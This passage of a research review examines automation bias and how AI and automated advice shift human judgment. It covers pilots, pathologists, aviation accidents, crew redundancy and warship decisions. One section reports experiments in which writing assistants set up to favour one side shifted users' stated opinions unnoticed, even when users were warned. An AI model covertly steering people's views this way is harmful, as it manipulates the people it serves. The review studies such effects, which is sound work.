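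In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They declined 41% of the time without the AI and 8% of the time with it. The effect was about as large when participants saw the advice without asking for it.

In one experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

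Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer. The rise in confidence also fits a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold and treated the AI's answer as strong evidence. Doing so would often be sensible, and the participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Better information about the aid's accuracy would help people who overrate its answers, but might do little for those who have lowered their threshold.

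### Options that pilots did not examine

Advice can also change which options a person examines. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a computer for planning routes around storms. All 30 could see the same weather data and draw their own routes. Ten had to draw every route themselves, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

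| Pilots, out of ten in each group | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: planned routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First case: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third case: planned routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third case: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, every pilot went north of the storm and all the chosen routes were reasonable. But six of the pilots who drew their own routes stayed further from the storm. Drawing the route one leg at a time had made them zoom in on a point where the shortest path passed close to the forecast storm, and they considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a complete route on a national map and decided it was fine.

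The computer's suggestions helped in the second case. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who had access to suggestions took the better northern route.

Layton and colleagues designed the third case to make the computer give bad advice. It treated the forecast as certain and proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. The computer automatically suggested this route to ten pilots, and four of them chose it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes. With groups this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the suggestion misled the pilots.

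Nine of the ten pilots who received the bad route automatically also planned a route in another direction, so they had not simply accepted the first suggestion. Several rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow label because it does not explain how the system's design led the pilots to compare the routes so unevenly.

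Those pilots could still draw any route they liked, but an analyst who receives ten targets from a system that has discarded 390 others has less opportunity to find options the system left out.

### Opinions that shift unnoticed

Unlike the pilots, who knew which route came from the computer, people who write with an AI's help may not notice that they are receiving advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed both in their writing and in a survey afterwards.

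*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not. The shift also appeared among those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

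Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on the experiments, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". He now writes down his own thoughts before consulting an AI.

Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range. The survey came soon after the writing, so it does not show how long the shift lasted. There is also no agreed right answer on the death penalty, and some writers may have changed their minds because a suggestion contained a good argument. But someone who reads arguments for only one side should allow for those left out, which is hard if they believe the selection is balanced. An officer who drafts an assessment with a similar assistant could face the same difficulty even if the assistant never makes an explicit recommendation.

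### When the movement is a distortion

Changing a judgment in response to advice is rational when the size of the change matches what the advice adds to the evidence a person already has. A captain who goes from 10% to 50% after a "hostile" label is being rational if the aid has the hit and false-alarm rates in the example above. The same change is a distortion if the label repeats evidence the captain has already counted, or if the captain would have given less weight to an equally reliable report from another source.

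A single outcome is not enough to tell which of these happened, but results over many cases are more informative. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who have accurate beliefs about the aid and combine evidence correctly cannot do worse on average with its advice than without it. So if a group does worse with advice on an identifiable kind of case, as the radiologists did when the AI was unsure, its members are either misjudging the aid or combining the evidence badly.

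This standard is hard to apply at sea because it requires error rates for the contacts the ship is facing. If a new type of friendly drone raises the aid's false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, a "hostile" label multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 3 instead of 9. The captain who started at odds of 1 to 9 should end at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If firing wrongly and failing to fire are equally bad, the captain should hold fire unless other evidence points to an attack. If failing to fire is ten times as bad as firing wrongly, the captain should fire at either false-alarm rate.

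## What time pressure changes

An officer may suspect that a "hostile" label is wrong and still have no time to find out. Checking the label is worthwhile when:

chance that the advice is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of the delay

Checking is possible only if there is enough time left for it. The formula assumes that checking reveals every error. If it reveals only half of them, the left-hand side is half as large.

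### When a check no longer fits

Suppose an aid labels an aircraft "hostile" and recommends firing, and such labels are wrong 5% of the time. The captain assigns a loss of 100 both to hitting a friendly aircraft and to letting an attacker through. Radioing the aircraft and waiting for an answer takes 40 seconds and always establishes whether it is hostile. But the wait leaves no time for a second shot, which raises a real attacker's chance of getting through by 2 percentage points.

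If the captain has 60 seconds to fire, firing at once has an expected loss of 5 (0.05 × 100). Checking first has an expected loss of 1.9 (0.95 × 0.02 × 100), so the captain should check.

If the captain has only 30 seconds, there is no time to finish the radio call. Firing at once still has an expected loss of 5, compared with 95 for holding fire. Following the aid without checking is now the best policy, even though one label in 20 is still wrong.

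But a short deadline is not always a reason to follow the aid. If 60% of these labels were wrong, firing would have an expected loss of 60 and holding fire an expected loss of 40, so a captain with no time to check should ignore the advice.

A quicker check can also change the answer. Suppose a ten-second look at whether the aircraft is climbing would catch half of the wrong labels. That would cut the expected loss from them from 5 to 2.5, so the look is worth taking if the delay adds less than 2.5 to the expected loss. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes, but the Carney's captain had nine to 20 seconds, enough for little more than a glance.

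### Pathologists against a countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how a deadline affects experts who receive AI advice. This is the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main example of deference. The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience.

Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working detection model, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

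Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was correctly above or below 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. They recorded automation bias when the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer while using it.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
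| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent, but with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The rate of about 7% also understates how often wrong AI advice misled people, because it is a share of all 280 estimates, including those where the AI was right.

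When the experts gave up a correct answer, their final answers were off by 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. The errors varied so much from case to case that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five, so the evidence that time pressure makes these errors worse is only suggestive.

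The evidence on reliance is firmer. The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant. The measure resembles the weight of advice but ignores direction, so it counts some movements away from the AI as reliance. For example, an expert who first estimated 30%, then lowered it to 20% after seeing the AI's 50%, would score 0.25. But a separate analysis that accounted for direction gave a similar result. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

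Relying more on the AI under a deadline can be good judgment. The experts' own estimates became less accurate when they had to hurry, so it made sense to give the AI's advice more weight. If the AI's typical error was 13.55 points, the same as an unhurried expert's, and their errors were unrelated, the ideal weight on the AI would be 0.50 without a time limit. It would rise to 0.56 (15.29² ÷ (15.29² + 13.55²)) once hurrying raised the expert's error to 15.29 points. The experts' actual reliance also rose by 0.06.

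Greater reliance on the AI makes errors larger when it is wrong and smaller when it is right. The countdown added 1.74 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone, but only 0.49 when they had the AI. The AI may have reduced the effect of hurrying, although the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four experience bands, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, as much as the countdown raised it. Experience may therefore protect people against bad advice but also lead them to ignore good advice.

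A ten-second countdown is mild time pressure by military standards. Pathologists normally make these estimates quickly by eye, and their usual time pressure comes from the backlog of samples. No patient's life depended on an answer within a minute.

### Why deadlines can also reduce reliance

Other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended on automation more when they were short of time. They also cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), whose participants predicted students' performance with an AI's help and stayed closer to its answer when they had to hurry. Participants who knew the subject were better at moving away from the AI's answer. Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied on an aid less under time pressure.

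One possible reason deadlines have opposite effects on different tasks is that advice takes time to use, though none of these results establishes this. Suppose an officer needs six seconds to examine a contact and four to read an aid's explanation. Ten seconds are enough for both, but with six the officer has to give up one of them. The officer will probably read a one-word label that appears first and cut the examination short, but may never reach a paragraph that appears later.

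A deadline can cause two kinds of error. An officer without time to examine a contact may follow a wrong label, and one without time to read the advice may miss a correct warning.

### Displays that report and displays that command

An aid can save a hurried person time by recommending an action instead of describing the situation. A status display might show that ice is building up on an aircraft's wing, leaving the pilot to work out what to do, while a command display might give an instruction to lower the nose.

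In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays with 27 pilots in a simulator. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches on which the aircraft met icing. The aid was a "smart icing system". Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that such a system is meant to measure in real time how ice is affecting the aircraft's performance and control, so that the whole aircraft acts as an ice sensor.

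Compared with pilots who had no aid, those who got accurate information from either display handled the ice better, and those who got inaccurate information performed worse. The harm from inaccurate information was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

A likely reason is that a command removes a step at which the pilot might notice a mistake. A pilot who reads "ice on the wing" has to work out a response, and may realise that the aircraft is not behaving as it would with ice there, whereas one who reads "lower the nose" can comply without thinking about where the ice is. The finding about unfamiliar conditions fits this account, because pilots who don't recognise a situation have less knowledge to draw on when questioning a command.

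With only nine pilots in each group, the experiment cannot show precisely how much worse wrong commands are. Its results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that people over-rely more on specific recommendations than on support for their own analysis. They also suggest that a command display is better when the aid is very accurate or the person has no time to work out a response, and that a status display is safer when the aid makes more mistakes and a few seconds remain for thought. A ship's crew may need both, since the same combat system has to deal with a missile seconds away and an unidentified aircraft minutes away.

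### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes how the Tupolev's crew received contradictory orders from a person and a machine.

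The air traffic controller in Zurich was directing all the traffic alone because the other controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. An assistant was with him but had no authority to control traffic, and the controller did not know why there were extra staff in the room. He had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus bound for nearby Friedrichshafen was taking up most of his attention. Maintenance work had disconnected his direct telephone lines and, without his knowledge, disabled the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting paths.

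Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich 11 times, but they couldn't reach the controller responsible for the two aircraft. He was therefore isolated even though a neighbouring centre was watching the same traffic.

The machine was TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without the controller. The units in two converging aircraft first warn both crews about nearby traffic. If the danger remains, the units tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

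| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the order to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down". |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to descend. |
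| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on TCAS's orders, but the controller did not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot pointed this out as well. |

Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet and descended about 1,100 feet before they collided. The Boeing's crew followed its first TCAS order accurately. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if the other crew had done the same.

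The Tupolev's crew made the opposite mistake to automation bias by following a person when the machine was right. But this does not establish algorithm aversion. The BFU suggested that the commander may have expected the controller to resolve the conflict, had reservations about letting TCAS override a controller, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft a complementary order. The investigators could not determine which of these reasons applied, or whether several did.

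The order of events may have mattered more than any distrust of machines. The BFU believed that the crew would have followed the TCAS instruction to climb if the controller had not already told them to descend. By the time the TCAS instruction came, the crew had begun the descent and thought the controller had solved the problem.

The pilots' instructions were also inconsistent. One passage in the aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, while another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid for when the crew had no contact with a controller. The pilots had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

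The Tupolev's crew could not have checked whether TCAS or the controller was right. The aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark, so the crews could not rely on sight to avoid each other. The controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not know that TCAS had given any orders. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from their left.

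The BFU concluded in its May 2004 report that pilots who stop to clarify a TCAS order may use up the time they need to avoid a collision. It therefore allowed pilots only to obey immediately and tell the controller afterwards. Three months after the accident, the BFU had recommended an international rule requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else.

Such a rule is set before an emergency, when experts have time to study the machine's error rate and decide how far to trust it. The rule also coordinates the two crews, which the simple model leaves out. TCAS protects two aircraft by giving them opposite orders, so one crew's obedience helps only if the other crew obeys too. The Boeing's crew followed the correct procedure and descended into the path of another aircraft, which was also descending although TCAS had told its crew to climb.

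Engineers had already developed a change to TCAS that would have reversed the two orders when the Tupolev kept descending. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order.

The flight recorders and simulations therefore provide strong evidence about what the crews did and what would have happened if they had acted differently, but much weaker evidence about why the commander followed the controller instead of TCAS. One collision also cannot show how often crews reject good TCAS orders, because nobody investigates flights in the same detail when the crew obeys and lands safely.

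### The flight director on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand.

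The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The correct response was to push the nose down. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed.

The flight director, a display that uses two bars to show which way to steer, may have influenced the pilot. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back several times without the crew doing anything. They returned again four seconds before the main stall warning. The flight director was then in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet per minute, and its horizontal bar signaled the pilot to raise the nose slightly.

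The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow this bar, perhaps believing that it would keep him at cruising height. It said the bars' return could make them seem more credible, since a pilot might assume that the system would display only valid orders. It concluded that this behaviour "probably played a role in the accident".

That conclusion is more cautious than some press coverage. The headline of AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) goes further than the investigators did, and The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* attributes the pilot's continued pulling up to the flight director's wrong instructions.

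The flight director cannot explain the whole accident. Twenty-eight seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, so an order that appeared four seconds before the warning did not start the climb. AIN reported that the flight data recorder had not stored the flight director's behaviour, so the investigators had to reconstruct it and compare it with a guess about where the pilot was looking.

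The BEA gave other possible reasons for his actions. He reduced the engines to idle and said he had the impression of speed, so he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He may have doubted the stall warning, which had sounded briefly earlier, or believed that the aircraft's automatic protections made a stall impossible. He may also have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning at take-off. The flight director's orders could have led him to about the same angle, so the memory and the orders may have reinforced each other.

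The pilots may not have noticed the stall warning. Neither mentioned it, and another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before it began. If the pilot did not hear the warning, he may have followed the flight director without knowing of the evidence against it, which would be the weak form of automation bias. It would be the strong form if he heard the warning but trusted the flight director more. The cockpit recordings cannot show which happened, or rule out that he was acting for another reason.

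The accident still illustrates the danger that Sarter and Schroeder found in their simulator. The pilot had lost his speed readings and had not practised for that situation at that height. He received an order to do the opposite of what he needed to. The aircraft was losing speed as it climbed, so each second of hesitation made recovery harder.

A procedure for unreliable speed readings already required crews to switch the flight director off. The crew did not start the procedure, and the BEA found that other crews had often failed to apply it as well. Devesh Agarwal reported on the site Bangalore Aviation that the investigators wanted European regulators to have Airbus review the flight director's design. The software might disengage it permanently in a stall, or make it display appropriate orders when the stall warning sounds. With either change, pilots would no longer have to remember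 to distrust a display in the few seconds when they could still save the aircraft.

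## Whether a second person catches the error

Air France 447 crashed with two copilots at the controls, and the Royal Majesty ran aground even though its second officer had lookouts beside him and a master to report to. But accidents are a biased sample, because nobody opens an inquiry when a colleague spots a wrong reading and the trip ends safely. To learn whether isolation is the problem, researchers have to compare people doing the same task alone and together.

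### Forty-eight students alone and 48 crews

Skitka tested this with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same simulator and kind of aid as in the earlier flight experiment, and got the same warning that the aid could fail. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, this time over four flights.

In each pair, the pilot kept the symbol on the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, and had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The problems stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation duties.

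Skitka had reasons to expect that a second person would help catch errors, and reasons to doubt it. Two people have two chances to notice a problem, and people often work harder at simple tasks when others are present. But Harkins and Szymanski had found that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people alone when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

Crew size made no significant difference to the number of omission or commission errors. Solo students and crews combined averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six.

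The experiment was large enough to rule out a big benefit but not a small one. An average of 1.85 misses is about 31% of the six unannounced events. If each member of a crew missed 31% and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews and 48 solo students, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.6, but it could easily have failed to detect a drop of half an event because scores varied widely between participants.

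Skitka also tested three kinds of training.

| What the students learned before flying | Average commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check every directive, and people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two specific kinds of error | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Skitka reports that it also cut them more than simply ordering people to check, but that result is less certain. If the three groups were the same size, a gap of 0.72 would occur by chance about one time in seven, given how much the scores varied. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong directives.

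None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that people can be suspicious of a wrong directive, but when the aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds them of the warning.

Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, right or wrong, so it did not show which ones needed checking. The word had no effect on either kind of error.

NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots, who also made both kinds of error when flying in crews. After a false engine-fire warning, crews "remembered" cues that were never there, as pilots had in earlier work by Mosier and colleagues. Skitka points out that every pilot in the Ames study flew in a two-person crew. The study therefore shows that a professional colleague does not eliminate the errors, but it cannot show whether a pilot alone would have made more.

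### Why two people check less than twice as much

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published article on the student crews, links automation bias to people's general tendency to use as little mental effort as possible. People can also save effort by relying on a colleague. Psychologists call it social loafing when someone works less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone. Skitka et al. did not record how often anyone looked at the gauges, so the student crews may have loafed, or the co-pilots may have noticed problems and spoken up too late.

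In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded participants' actual checks of an automated system. The 36 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. Over 48 minutes, the system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times and announced its planned response. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners could not see each other's screens and were told not to talk.

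Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. The second person therefore added at most about 13 checked diagnoses. This gap narrowed during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less.

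The pairs lost some of the benefit of a second person because each partner checked fewer diagnoses, not because both skipped the same ones. If both partners had kept checking 112 diagnoses and chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137 between them. Two people who each check 85 independently cover about 120, close to the actual 125. The partners may not have been aware that they were checking fewer, since they reported about as much motivation as the people working alone.

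*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) strengthens this explanation because it varied people's incentive to check. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. Others who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person.

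Adding more people could make things worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, a team of two or three still does better than one person, but a larger team eventually does worse. Most of the 10 to 20 sailors in a destroyer's combat information centre have different jobs, so the calculation applies only to those who are supposed to make the same check.

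A second person's check can work well when it comes after the first person's. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second partner inspecting each image after the first.

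In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector put in less effort than a person working alone. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first inspector's marks. The second inspectors spent less time searching and raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, and the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

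Cymek also describes an experiment in which people proofread a document after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when that reader had been less reliable. People seem to check a reliable colleague's work less carefully, much as they do with a reliable aid.

These results suggest that a second person can be useful. However, the inspectors examined the images themselves instead of judging a machine's advice, so no aid had steered both of them towards the same mistake. The extra false alarms also matter more on a warship. If either of two officers can have a contact declared hostile, the ship will miss fewer attackers but fire on more friendly aircraft. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

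### When both people miss the same error

A second person is most useful when the two people's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each person misses an error with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 when the misses are unrelated to 1 when both people always miss the same errors. Then:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The chance that both people miss an error is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that both would miss it if their misses were unrelated. The second is the added chance that comes from what they have in common, such as a display, a training course or a sleepless night.

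| Chance that each person misses the error | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.8 | Both miss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 8.2% | 10% |

If two people each miss half of all errors and their misses are unrelated, the second check halves the number of errors that get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, the second check removes only a tenth. Correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when each person misses few errors. At a 10% miss rate, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 makes a joint miss about eight times as likely, so a safety case that multiplies two small error rates together can badly understate the risk.

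Shared displays raise r, the correlation between the officers' misses, because everyone who looks only at a screen that has filtered out a real missile will miss it, however alert they are. Loafing raises p, each officer's chance of missing an error. Together, these effects can cancel almost all the benefit of a second officer. Suppose an officer working alone misses 30% of errors, but two officers working together each relax and miss 40%, with r at 0.5. The pair will then miss 28% of errors (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24), only two percentage points fewer than the officer working alone.

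If solo students in Skitka's experiment missed 1.85 events and r was 0.8, the formula implies that crews would have missed about 1.6. The experiment was too small to detect such a small improvement.

### What a colleague's agreement is worth

A shared display can lead both people to miss an error. It can also give the commander unjustified confidence, because he or she may treat a colleague's repetition of the aid's label as independent evidence.

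The earlier aid had a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and its "hostile" label moved a captain from odds of 1:9 to even odds. If a colleague then looks at the same label and says "hostile", the odds should stay even, because the colleague has added no new information. If the captain instead treats the remark as a separate judgment that is as accurate as the aid, the odds rise to 9:1. A second colleague's reading of the same label, treated the same way, would raise them to 81:1.

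Agarwal's radiologists made the same mistake with an AI, except that here a person passes on the duplicate. The mistake can determine whether a ship fires. The captain in that example needed odds of 4:1 before firing. The label alone fell short of those odds, but the label and one duplicate appear to exceed them.

Most colleagues sometimes form their own judgment instead of repeating the aid's label. Suppose an officer repeats the label 80% of the time and otherwise makes a separate judgment that is 90% accurate, like the aid's. After a "hostile" label, this officer will agree in 98% of cases where the contact is hostile (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 82% of cases where it is harmless (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). The officer's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by only about 1.2, which raises the captain's estimate from 50% to 54%.

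A habitually deferential officer contradicts the label only after thinking about the contact separately. The officer objects in 2% of cases where the contact is hostile and 18% where it is harmless, so an objection divides the odds that it is hostile by 9 and lowers the captain's estimate from 50% to 10%. Although this officer's agreement adds almost no information, an objection is as informative as a fully independent opinion.

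The captain benefits only if the officer speaks up. The student co-pilots had to interrupt a pilot who was about to press a button. Warship crews have failed to speak up, as when the crew of USS Sides stayed silent in 1988 and the crew of USS Gettysburg did not provide backup in 2024.

### First officers left alone in an A350

The most direct recent evidence about isolation itself comes from civil aviation. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

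Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger's medical condition steadily worsened. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. Each began while the captain was out of the cockpit and a senior first officer was flying alone. The captain returned about two minutes after the first officer called for help, but was supposed to stay out of decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate the time a person needs to recover from sleep.

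In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer began diverting to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In four of those eight, the crew corrected the choice of airport once the captain was back on duty. One first officer had picked Lisbon, where the only open runway direction would have meant landing with a significant tailwind, and recognised the error only when going through the decision with the captain.

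Other first officers put off the decision. One had lost both hydraulic systems and was instructed to land as soon as possible, but flew on towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which reduced the landing options in the British Isles. Isolation can therefore lead to a hasty decision or a late one. "There was no double-checking as when together", one pilot said.

The captains seem to have been more useful than Skitka's co-pilots. They had not taken part in the first decision, they had authority to reverse it, and they could read the aircraft's record of failures before hearing the first officer's account. Rutten and colleagues warn that this advantage is easily lost. A captain who starts with the first officer's briefing learns more about that officer's reasoning but may also adopt the same diagnosis.

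In the study, no crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so nobody knows how many of the four corrected choices a normal crew would have avoided. The captains had not slept but had waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, knowing that something was about to go wrong. Rutten and colleagues intended the study to identify hazards, not to measure how common they are.

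Several pilots wanted an automated system that would give the lone pilot a second opinion by recommending an airport based on the weather and the aircraft's landing performance. The study did not test one. Such a system might have warned the first officer about the tailwind at Lisbon. But if it used the same weather report as the pilot, it would repeat any error in that report, and nobody else would be in the cockpit to question its recommendation.

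In the wider project's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found no technology or procedure that could replace one pilot's cross-check of another. An aircraft system might check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot would have to check the rest personally, and people are bad at finding their own mistakes. The project's literature review also found little evidence about how being alone in a cockpit for a long time affects pilots. In a separate simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

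EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the proposed arrangement is as safe as flying with two pilots. It decided to focus on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. The conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, but it does not measure how much worse a lone pilot's judgment is. Several of EASA's concerns, including sudden illness, sleepiness and toilet breaks, have nothing to do with how pilots weigh advice.

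### Crews that cannot ask outside

Submariners, winter crews at polar stations and astronauts have colleagues around them but may be unable to get timely help from anyone else. The experiments comparing individuals with crews are a poor guide to their situation because they removed a colleague, not outside advice. After months together, crew members may also reason about their equipment in the same way, which would make them more likely to make the same mistakes. An outside engineer with separate data could offer a more independent view, but it might arrive too late to use.

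Spaceflight simulations can recreate these conditions by giving a crew a virtual assistant and delaying replies from the ground. But if every crew has both the assistant and the delay, researchers can't tell which one caused a crew's errors. To separate the effects, they need four groups of crews, one for each combination of assistant or no assistant and delayed or prompt replies. If wrong advice from the assistant adds three errors when replies are delayed but one when they are prompt, isolation has made crews more vulnerable to the advice. If it adds two errors in both cases, isolation hasn't changed that vulnerability, even if isolated crews make more errors overall.

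The same design would work for captains with and without an independent colleague, but none of the experiments above varied both isolation and AI advice. Skitka varied the aid in one flight experiment and whether participants worked alone in the other, and the aid was not AI. In the A350 study, first officers were alone but had no system that recommended an airport.

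## Warship and air-defence cases

Investigators of real shootdowns can study a commander, a crew and a machine acting together in combat, whereas experimenters cannot put a participant in charge of live missiles. However, investigators cannot rerun a shootdown with one part changed, as experimenters can with a test. Three shootdowns, in 1988, 2003 and 2024, involved systems that help a crew decide whether an aircraft is hostile.

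### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing normally along its assigned route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven minutes between take-off and impact from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

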